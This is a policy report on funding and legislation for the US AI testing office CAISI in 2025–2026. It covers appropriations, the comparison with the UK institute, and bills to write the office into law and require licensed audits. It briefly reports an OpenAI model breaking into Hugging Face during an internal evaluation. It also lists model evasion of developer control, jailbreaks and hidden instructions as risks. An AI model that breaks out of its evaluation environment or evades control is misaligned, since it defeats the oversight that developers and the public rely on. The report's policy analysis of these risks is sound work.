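Congress did not grant the increase. In March 2025 it extended the previous year's funding terms through the end of September, keeping both the cut to NIST and the institute's $10 million limit. This is only weak evidence that appropriators disliked the request, because a full-year extension mostly carries old budgets forward.

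### Smaller coalitions in 2025 and 2026

The next letter, which Public Knowledge (2025) published, had 24 signatories. On 15 May 2025, they asked the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its commerce, justice and science subcommittee for an additional $47.7 million, almost exactly the sum in the first letter.

The figure came from the Biden administration's March 2024 budget and was by then more than a year old. NIST had not yet submitted a request for fiscal 2026, and President Trump's budget outline had a single line for the agency, with no reference to AI. The coalition was therefore asking Congress for funding that the new administration had not requested.

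The signatories complained about NIST's budget and buildings, many of which were in such disrepair that researchers had to improvise. They did not mention job losses at the agency.

Twenty-six outside organizations and no members of Congress signed the letter for fiscal 2027, dated 21 April 2026. The signatories asked the same four House leaders to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, but this time they named no sum (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They presented the money as support for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

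Most of the large companies had stopped signing by then. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to sign in 2025, and none signed in 2026. Ten organizations signed all three letters, most of them nonprofits. A company that signed in 2024 was supporting the president's budget, but signing in the next two years meant asking Congress to spend more on NIST than the president wanted. A company that needed the administration's goodwill might have preferred not to sign. The organizers may also have approached fewer companies.

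The table shows what the coalitions' letters requested, what the administration requested, and what Congress allowed for the office. The coalitions' 2025 and 2026 requests cover all of NIST's AI work, so the columns are not directly comparable.

| Fiscal year | Coalition's request | Administration's request | Provided for the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None; Congress acted before the first letter | Not applicable | Up to $10 million |
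| 2025 | About $48 million more for NIST's AI work | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work | Up to $10 million |
| 2026 | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work | No AI figure in the May 2025 outline | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | An increase, with no sum | About $27 million for CAISI | Undecided as of 6 December 2026 |

### What Congress provided for fiscal 2026

The 2025 coalition got a better result for NIST than for the testing office. The Trump administration had proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million. Congress refused, and in January 2026 it approved $1.847 billion for the agency, up from $1.157 billion. The vote was 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

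In MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, ARI welcomed a "major increase" for NIST. The agency's total budget rose by about $690 million, but $663 million of the new budget was for earmarks, projects that individual members of Congress had chosen. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that without earmarks the budget grew by only $27 million, all of it for construction and repairs. Funding for the laboratory programmes fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

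Appropriators divided the money further in an explanatory statement, which accompanies a spending law and contains instructions for agencies on how to use the funds. They set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI. NIST could therefore spend more than $55 million on AI, but the statement did not guarantee CAISI the full $10 million.

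Congress did use the law to influence the office's work. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*, lawmakers directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models. They also addressed staffing, which the coalition had not mentioned. Agencies could not shift funds to cut more than 5% of a programme's employees without congressional approval, and they had to give 45 days' notice of layoffs. These rules covered every agency in the bill and gave CAISI some protection from a sudden reorganization.

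### How $10 million becomes $15 million

CAISI has had more to spend than its appropriation. Transformer puts its funding for 2026 at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the office is spreading over two years:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, oversees the fund. Congress created it in 2017 to pay for modernizing agencies' technology. The loan appears to be the $10 million award that the institute received in July 2024. In GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), officials justified the award by saying that agencies had no standard way to evaluate an AI system before using it, and that they expected a shared testing centre to save the government billions of dollars.

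The award does not raise the office's permanent budget, and some of it may have to be repaid. Since February 2024 the fund had required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). If that rule applied here, CAISI or its parent agency owes at least $5 million. The $15 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the office can spend this year, but not of what Congress is willing to give it.

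### The comparison with the UK institute

Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If the comparison uses the same article's $15 million estimate of CAISI's funding, the British budget is a little under $90 million, or nearly nine times the $10 million appropriation alone. Estimates of the gap can therefore differ widely depending on whether they count the loan.

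Neither ratio covers all US spending on testing. Other agencies contribute experts and facilities to CAISI's national security tests, presumably paying for at least some of them from their own budgets. A full comparison would include that help and any similar help the British institute receives from other departments.

Some evidence suggests that the extra money buys better results. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. But these documents include only what the companies chose to credit publicly. In June 2026, the Trump administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, which makes its work harder to judge from outside.

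### The fiscal 2027 budget

The largest specific request for CAISI's budget has come from the White House, not from a coalition. The administration asked for an additional $16 million for fiscal 2027, which would raise the office's budget to $27 million. According to the House Science Committee's briefing document for a July hearing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), about $11 million of the increase would expand evaluations of American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. Another $5 million would support research and the publication of evaluations, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". The request would also pay for 34 new AI positions.

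NIST's slides give a total of $28 million. The difference from the committee's document seems to come from about $1 million in routine adjustments to NIST's AI budget, which only the slides include in CAISI's increase. Both totals start from a current budget of about $11 million, slightly more than the $10 million in the explanatory statement.

The same request would cut NIST's budget by 54%, or 28% excluding earmarks. Quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. CAISI is funded from the same account as NIST's laboratories, so when the account shrinks, a larger share for CAISI leaves less for the others. This helps explain why the 2026 coalition asked Congress to fund all of NIST, even though the White House already supported an increase for CAISI. CAISI may also need the other laboratories, since testing whether a model gives dangerous help with biology requires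 people who understand biology.

House appropriators proposed more for NIST overall than the White House had requested, but slightly less for its laboratory programmes, which would get $725.4 million. McKenzie (2026), in *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*, put the House proposal for the agency at around $1 billion without earmarks, about $160 million below the 2026 level. The committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026).

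The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST. Neither chamber's total for NIST determines how much CAISI will receive.

Congress had passed none of the regular spending bills when the fiscal year began. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) describes a stopgap law that runs until 11 December and keeps military construction spending largely at 2026 levels. If the same terms apply to CAISI, its budget is still about $10 million a year.

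### Whether a statute would bring more money

Annual appropriations have kept the office running through a change of administration. But its supporters have to win the money again each year, and Congress can leave the office out of a later spending law without repealing anything.

Many supporters want a statute partly because they expect it to help with funding. The October 2024 coalition asked for legal authority and resources together. Jay Obernolte's 2026 bill to write CAISI into law would authorize $20 million a year, and he thinks the office will eventually need closer to $100 million. Without a statute, Congress has not agreed on what the office must do, so appropriators have little basis for judging whether $10 million is enough and can easily repeat last year's figure. If a law listed the office's duties and authorized a sum, supporters could point to the gap between that sum and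 the money provided.

The office needs more money partly to hire staff. At the July hearing, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he said people with the skills to test models can earn far more in the private sector. He wanted the office to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty".

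The evidence that a statute brings money is mixed. The White House proposed to more than double CAISI's budget when the office had no statute, apparently because evaluating American and Chinese models suited the administration's priorities. The administration has also proposed to end a programme that does have a statute, the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, in fiscal 2027. Congress established this NIST programme, which helps smaller manufacturers, by law in 1988.

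House appropriators would keep the partnership at its current $175 million, more than 17 times what CAISI receives. The partnership's statute may have helped protect that funding, but its national network of centres may have helped too, because it gives many members of Congress local manufacturers to defend, and CAISI has no comparable local constituency.

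## The 2026 bills to write the testing office into law

Two bills before Congress would write CAISI into law while keeping testing voluntary. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026, and the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) on 25 June.

Between those dates the argument for a statute changed. Supporters had mostly worried that a future president might abolish the office, but by late June the sitting administration had replaced CAISI's new director within days, restricted Anthropic's newest models with little apparent regard for the office's tests, and reportedly told the office to stop publishing results.

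### CAISI's loss of influence

According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Obernolte was following a recommendation from the previous Congress's bipartisan AI task force when he argued in January that each new administration should not have to create its own agency. By his reasoning, the office was most at risk when the presidency changed hands, and it had already survived one such change.

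In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but then gave the job to Chris Fall, who had headed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August that Burns had lost the post four days into his tenure. Khanna (2026) added that many people attributed this to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

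According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department selected Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding, and a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that officials forced Burns out after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job, but either way the administration could replace the office's head at will.

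Fall resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July but gave no reason, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily and was still doing both jobs in November.

The office also had little part in the year's most important decisions about American models. Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when Lutnick restricted access to them in June, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) puts much of the blame on personality clashes between officials and the company. Fall then held technical meetings with Anthropic, but it was Bessent and Wiles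 who pressed the Commerce Department to work towards reopening access. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks.

CAISI also played only a peripheral part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the named participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI. Much of this evidence, though not the list of Gold Eagle's participants, comes from unnamed officials, who may exaggerate their own part in events or play down a rival's.

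On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal revealed the order to stop publishing. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, cited the report in a letter to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June, the day after the House committee's vote (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that published tests help outside researchers, and that CAISI's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He accepted a leading role for the National Security Agency and asked that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". Khanna, whose complaint was narrower, wanted to know why the office had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

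The halt does not cover everything CAISI writes. In late 2026, NIST was inviting comments on the office's draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. NDTV also reported that CAISI had published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by July. Z.ai released that model in June, so the office may have issued at least one test report after the reported order.

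By November, CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others in the story think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

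The problem was that nobody in the government or at the AI companies was legally required to consider CAISI's findings, although none of these events threatened to close the office.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act

Young and Cantwell wrote their bill before any of this happened, and they kept most of their 2024 design. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would establish the center at NIST within 90 days of enactment. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems.

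The bill gives the center 17 functions. Some are close to what CAISI does now, such as assessing AI systems, supporting red-teaming and examining safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Others have little to do with frontier models:

- keeping a list, with the Labor Department, of occupations that need training in AI
- examining weak points in the supply of semiconductors
- studying how the government could use AI to combat fraud
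- setting minimum quality standards for scientific data used in training

This breadth may have helped the sponsors win support, because many organizations could find something in the list they wanted. It would also let a Commerce Secretary with no interest in testing dangerous capabilities assign the office other lawful work instead.

As in the 2024 bill, the center could assess systems using public or volunteered information, and a joint programme of NIST and the Energy Department would offer voluntary tests. Companies that sell foundation models could use the programme, as could those that build software agents or robots on them. The programme would also have to consider whether its tests should cover models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might help someone create a pandemic pathogen. The programme would end after seven years.

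The bill does not specify how much funding the center would receive. NIST would generally have to reimburse the Energy Department for using the department's computers and staff, although the bill includes a waiver. A test that needs a national laboratory's classified facilities could therefore leave the center with less money for salaries.

Companies would keep considerable control over what they shared, because the bill retains the 2024 rule that only the developer and the center may see material the developer marks as confidential. The center could pass on aggregated information with identifying details removed. That would work for a report on industry trends, but it would be much less useful if one unreleased model gave good advice on nerve agents, since other agencies would need to know which model it was. The bill also keeps the 2024 exemption from public disclosure and gives NIST no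 new enforcement power.

Ted Cruz's main objection from 2024 still applies, because NIST could seek alliances on AI standards without a vote in Congress. China could not join such an alliance until the US Trade Representative found that it had kept its World Trade Organization commitments, but Cruz was concerned about agreements with allies.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte's bill focuses much more on security. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated three days before the markup, would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. NIST would have 60 days to establish the center.

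The director would have to evaluate "covered" AI systems made in the United States and in countries the law treats as foreign adversaries. The center would have 180 days to publish a definition of a covered system, based on characteristics and capabilities that matter for national or economic security. It would work with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Because the bill does not define covered systems by computing power, the definition could include a small model with dangerous skills in biology, which a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss. But a company could not tell from the statute alone whether its next model was covered.

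Evaluations of American companies' systems would be voluntary. The director would have to set up a process for developers to agree to classified or unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The director would have to evaluate American systems but would have no right to obtain unreleased ones. The bill does not specify whether tests should take place before or after release.

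The center would also examine how well developers protect their systems against attacks. These include jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards; instructions hidden in material a model reads; and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. The center would report on whether companies were adopting voluntary standards and what obstacles they faced.

Obernolte's bill treats company information differently from the Senate bill, which matters for national security tests. The center would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer provided, but the bill does not stop it from sharing that information with another federal agency. The bill keeps Obernolte's 2024 rule that no level of government may use the information to regulate the company that supplied it, and there is still no exception for emergencies. The director would have no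 power to regulate, make rules or enforce them.

Four other provisions bear on the events of 2026:

- The Commerce Secretary would appoint a director with suitable experience within three months of enactment.
- The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process that it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.
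- The director "may" publish evaluations.
- The Secretary would report to Congress each year on the center's budget and goals, on new AI capabilities that could affect security, and on how American systems compare with those of foreign adversaries.

The committee had this text two weeks after the Wall Street Journal report and during the dispute over Anthropic's models. The provision on interagency meetings has no equivalent in Obernolte's 2024 bill as introduced, and it looks like an attempt to keep the office from being left out again.

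The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, about double the office's current appropriation. It would also let the Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules on recruitment and pay. The section would expire five years after enactment, although the bill's sponsor wanted a "long-term mission". If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the office would keep its legal basis through the next change of president, in January 2029, and lose it near the end of 2031.

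A third bill, the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), partly overlaps with the other two. Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced it on 27 April as a package of more than 20 earlier proposals. Its section on CAISI closely follows the 2024 House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *American Leadership in AI Act*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that H.R. 8516 had not had a markup by 26 November.

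| | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | American Leadership in AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run the office | NIST's director; no separate head named | A director appointed by the Commerce Secretary | NIST's director or a designee |
| Evaluations | Assess systems from public or volunteered information | Must evaluate American and foreign-adversary systems; companies take part by agreement | May evaluate and benchmark AI |
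| Sharing company information with other agencies | Only in aggregate if the company marks it confidential | Allowed | Allowed |
| Using it to regulate the company | Not addressed | Barred | Barred |
| New enforcement power | None | None | None |
| Authorized funding | No amount | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $10 million for fiscal 2027 |
| Expiry | None for the office; seven years for the joint testing programme | Five years | Six years |

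### Whether CAISI should leave NIST

Obernolte's bill would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the center out of NIST, either to another part of the department or into an agency of its own. If the Secretary did the study, the findings would go to the science and commerce committees within 30 days, with recommendations on the center's powers and funding.

Two people familiar with the House committee's discussions told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered a bigger move, to the Department of Energy, Defense or State. They saw a possible conflict in housing the office in the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, because a safety test may count against a valuable product. The Energy Department has national security experience and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Defense and State Departments know more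 about military uses and diplomacy.

The conflict of interest is real, but the events of June are a poor example of it. Commerce itself blocked Anthropic's models, which an agency putting industry first would be unlikely to do. Moving CAISI to the Energy Department would not have helped much if the decision depended on who could reach the president.

Moving CAISI out of NIST would also have drawbacks. NIST does not regulate companies, and they may share more with an office that cannot punish them. CAISI also relies on NIST's other laboratories and its long-standing relationships with standards bodies. Kratsios wants the office to focus on standards, which is another reason to keep it in NIST. The case for leaving would be stronger if Congress wanted the office to license private auditors, as another draft by Obernolte proposes, because licensing is closer to regulation than anything CAISI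 does now. Transformer does not expect a move soon.

### The endorsers and their reasons

On the day the Senate bill was introduced, the Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) collected statements of support from five organizations. None of the statements could have been a reaction to Burns's removal, which came later.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, paid the most attention to the testing office, CAISI. Paul Lekas, its head of policy, said the British institute had ten times more staff and funding, and that the bill would give CAISI "needed authorities". His comparison is a good argument for a bigger budget, but the bill he endorsed authorizes no money for CAISI and mostly gives it authority to do things it can already do.

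The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), valued the bill's provisions on research, access to public data and voluntary standards. Hodan Omaar, a policy manager there, treated the bill mainly as a measure to promote innovation. SeedAI's founder, Austin Carson, liked the joint testing facilities and the prize competitions for AI in science and manufacturing. He thought American leadership in AI depended on public institutions as well as companies.

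The Alliance for Secure AI came closest to a safety argument. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that leadership "means nothing if the models we develop can't be trusted". He also wanted Congress to follow the bill with legislation on AI's effects on workers and families.

ARI's statement was mild for a group that wants compulsory testing. Its president, Brad Carson, praised cooperation between government and industry and said the bill would help the United States stay ahead in "the global AI race". Two months later he was blunter about the American Leadership in AI Act. He called it thoughtful, but MacKenzie reports in *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill* that he warned Congress not to treat it as a reason to override state laws. He said that if the bill was a prologue to a national framework, the first act had to be "mandatory testing and evaluation, not preemption".

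Carson and SIIA could therefore both support the Senate bill while hoping for different legislation later. The bill suits both because it leaves open whether testing should be compulsory. For the same reason, their support is weak evidence of how either would respond to a later bill that settled the question.

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* has a shorter list of supporters, naming SeedAI and ITI, which had helped lead both 2024 letters. ITI's president asked for permanent authorization in 2024, but this bill would authorize the office for five years. Of the organizations in these lists, only SeedAI backed both of the main 2026 bills.

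Obernolte's 2024 bill had 11 endorsers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their absence in 2026 probably does not mean they opposed a statute, since by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Obernolte's committee may have collected fewer endorsements because the bill was one of ten in a package. He still went into the markup with less visible industry support than in 2024, although he turned out not to need it.

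### The markup of 25 June

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously. The 29-0 vote that Roll Call reported from the session was on a companion bill, the CREATE AI Act. The unanimity on both bills was a clear change from the party-line fights over the Senate bill in 2024.

Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, presented the bill as a limited step. In a statement after the vote, the committee emphasized voluntary cooperation with industry and the ban on regulation. Members of both parties could accept those terms, and the remaining disagreement was over money.

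Obernolte called the $20 million in his bill "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, because the center would have too many duties for the smaller sum, and another to remove the cap of 15 on specially hired experts. He withdrew both, saying that the right numbers were not yet clear and that the committee would know more when the bill was ready for the House floor. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, later said she would have supported the increase.

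Another obstacle was a House rule that bars a bill from authorizing more money for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI, according to Transformer. Its sources said the rule had stopped amendments before members could formally introduce them, but Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered his and then withdrew it. Both accounts could be true if he raised the amendment to put the figure on record, knowing that members could not adopt it. Babin came close to saying so when he asked members not to authorize the office in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill".

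The $20 million was the most the committee could authorize, and nobody had based it on the cost of the center's duties. The $100 million figure was not much better grounded, since Obernolte conceded he did not know how much CAISI needed.

Four weeks later, at a July hearing, Obernolte said that an incident at OpenAI "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", FedScoop reported. OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The incident was a good argument for having government experts who understand such failures, but H.R. 9363 would have given them no role in the test unless OpenAI had invited them.

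The bill then stalled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills the committee had approved had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and suggested combining the pieces into one bill for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped to pass the broader package before the new Congress met on 3 January. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that the package would provide $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

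Combining the bills could bring the office more money, but it would tie an uncontroversial measure to a dispute over state AI laws that has divided the parties. H.R. 9363 had not become law by 6 December, and the Senate bill appears not to have had a committee vote under Cruz. Both will lapse in January unless Congress acts first, but Cruz will lose the chairmanship under the new Senate's Democratic majority.

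### What a statute would have changed

If H.R. 9363 had been in force from the start of 2026, the Commerce Department could still have replaced Burns after four days, because the bill does not set a term of office for the director or limit the reasons for removal. It requires the director to have relevant experience, but both Burns and Fall could claim that. The bill also might not have forced the department to replace Fall, because its three-month deadline runs from enactment and appears to cover only the first appointment.

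The director's right to join interagency discussions would have mattered more. With it, the White House could not have excluded CAISI as easily from Gold Eagle, a formal programme involving several departments. The right might have made no difference to the decision on Anthropic's models if that was settled in private conversations with the president's advisers rather than in official meetings. The bill would require the White House to let the director join interagency discussions, but not to wait for a test result or explain why it had rejected one.

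One clause, a ban on using company information for regulation, might even have reduced the office's influence over that decision. CAISI had apparently tested Mythos days before Lutnick acted. If Anthropic had supplied the model under a voluntary agreement, the ban could have prevented the Commerce Department from relying on the results. Lawyers could dispute whether an export restriction counts as regulation here, and whether a test result is information that the company "provided". But a cautious official might have kept the results out of the decision altogether. This protection for voluntary testing would then have made it less useful to the people deciding what to do about a dangerous model.

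The order to stop publishing would probably have stood under the bill as well, because the bill leaves publication to the director's judgement. A director who wanted to resist could have cited the text, but would also have known how quickly Burns lost his job. The annual report offers firmer protection, because the Secretary would have to give Congress a comparison of American and foreign capabilities whatever the White House thought of publishing individual tests. Budd and Khanna could only ask the administration to explain itself, whereas with a statute they could have asked why it was not carrying out a duty that Congress had imposed.

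The Senate bill would have done less. It does not provide for a separate director, a place in White House discussions or the publication of tests on particular models. Its advantage is that the office would not expire.

Transformer and Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, still see value in the House bill. Stability might attract better staff, and Bullock thinks the extra money would let CAISI do its present work "maybe a little bit better". That is a fair estimate, since the bill's sponsors mainly wanted to secure an existing office. To prevent a repeat of 2026, Congress would also have to give the director a fixed term and require the center to publish its assessments, except for classified and confidential material. Neither change would require companies to submit models, and developers might volunteer fewer if they expected unfavourable results to become public.

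## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into statute would keep testing voluntary, but he also proposed making outside checks of frontier models compulsory. On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They introduced a rewritten version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Under both texts, the largest developers would have to hire licensed private auditors and give them access to their systems, and states would lose the power to make some AI laws.

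Consumer groups, unions and state lawmakers opposed the draft, mostly because of how one provision would affect state laws. The sponsors narrowed that provision in July, and several critics then praised the bill. In November, after her party won both chambers, Trahan proposed to let stricter state laws stand.

### What the June draft would require

Roll Call reported that four other House members, two from each party, joined in releasing the 269-page draft. Most of it concerns workforce training, cybersecurity and research, but the first title deals with frontier models.

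The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model by the usual threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the developer's later fine-tuning toward it. A company that had trained a frontier model and took in more than $50 million in the previous year would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious incidents. A company that took in more than $500 million would also need a published safety framework and regular audits. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies above $500 million.

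The draft is aimed at catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. It counts only certain causes:

- the model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that is not publicly available
- the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
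- the model evades the control of its developer or user

Within a year of enactment, each large developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would explain which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also cover the security of the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards. The company would set its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous, but the Commerce Secretary could issue rules on them.

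The report on each new model would include the results of the company's risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. The company could publish the report on the day of release, so the requirement would not give anyone time to object beforehand.

Developers would have 15 days to tell CAISI about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, the loss of control over a model or a failure of its safeguards. If an incident put people in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continued would count as a new one, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million. The US Attorney General could sue for the penalty, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to the scheme.

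### Licensed private auditors

The draft's main innovation is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor with a government licence to check an AI developer's safety practices. CAISI would run the system:

1. An organization applies to CAISI with a plan that describes its tests, how it will confirm that a developer has fixed a problem, and how it will keep up with new technology.
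2. CAISI's director grants a licence after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
3. Each large developer hires an IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. It must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
4. The IVO reports to CAISI on whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework is good enough, and recommends corrections.
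5. The developer replies to CAISI within 30 days, and the IVO gives an opinion on whether the promised corrections are adequate.

An IVO would have seven days to report anything it learned that undermined an earlier finding. CAISI could also order extra audits, for instance after an incident.

A framework is good enough, under the draft, if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose an auditor estimates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is

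$100 billion × 1/10,000 = $10 million a year

Any model worth more than $10 million a year to society would pass. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $1 billion, and many models might fail. The result therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. The draft sets no upper limit on risk, so it allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. It also doesn't require the people who benefit to be the people at risk.

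The developer would choose and pay the IVO that audits it, which gives the IVO a reason to avoid harsh findings. The licensing rules are meant to counter this with conflict-of-interest requirements and the threat of losing the license. But the draft would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits if a model they had audited caused a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

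These provisions would require developers to give private auditors access to their models. CAISI's own evaluations would still rely on public or volunteered information, although its director could demand the unredacted audit reports and the material behind them. The draft would not let CAISI delay a release, and the audits would take place on a set schedule, so a developer could release a model between them.

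The draft would also establish CAISI in law with 27 duties and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times its current appropriation. CAISI could charge fees to IVOs and large developers. But the draft keeps Obernolte's ban on using information from companies to regulate them. Read literally, the ban conflicts with CAISI's role in receiving the audits and referring violations for prosecution. A court would probably let the specific enforcement powers prevail, but the sponsors left the ban out of the July bill.

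### The three-year bar on state laws

Preemption means federal law overrides state law. The draft would stop any state from enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what happens before release, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still apply general laws, such as fraud laws, and regulate how people and companies use AI after its release.

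The draft's bar on state law would cover any AI model, while the federal rules that would replace state law cover only models above 10^26 operations. For example, a state could not require safety tests before the release of a small model designed for biology, and the draft would not require them either.

The timing would also leave a gap in the first year, because the bar on state laws on AI development would begin on the day of enactment, while companies would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. The bar, the federal duties and CAISI's legal basis would all end after three years unless Congress renewed them. The country would get about four rounds of audits in return for the three-year bar.

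Supporters can answer that the expiry date was a safeguard, because Congress would have to return to the subject soon. Developers would also have a reason to accept a renewal, since they would lose their protection from state laws if the federal duties lapsed. But Congress might renew the bar on state laws and let the audits expire.

### Opposition to the draft

The sponsors were reviving the idea of limiting state AI laws, which had already failed in Congress. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".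 Many advocacy groups therefore read the June draft as another attempt to free the industry from state laws, although it included federal obligations that the 2025 moratorium lacked.

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organized a letter from more than 130 groups opposing the draft, and 203 state lawmakers, whose own powers the draft would limit, signed another. Hendrix reported that Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, also objected to the bar on state laws. BSA and ITI, two trade associations that had campaigned for the testing office in 2024, supported the draft.

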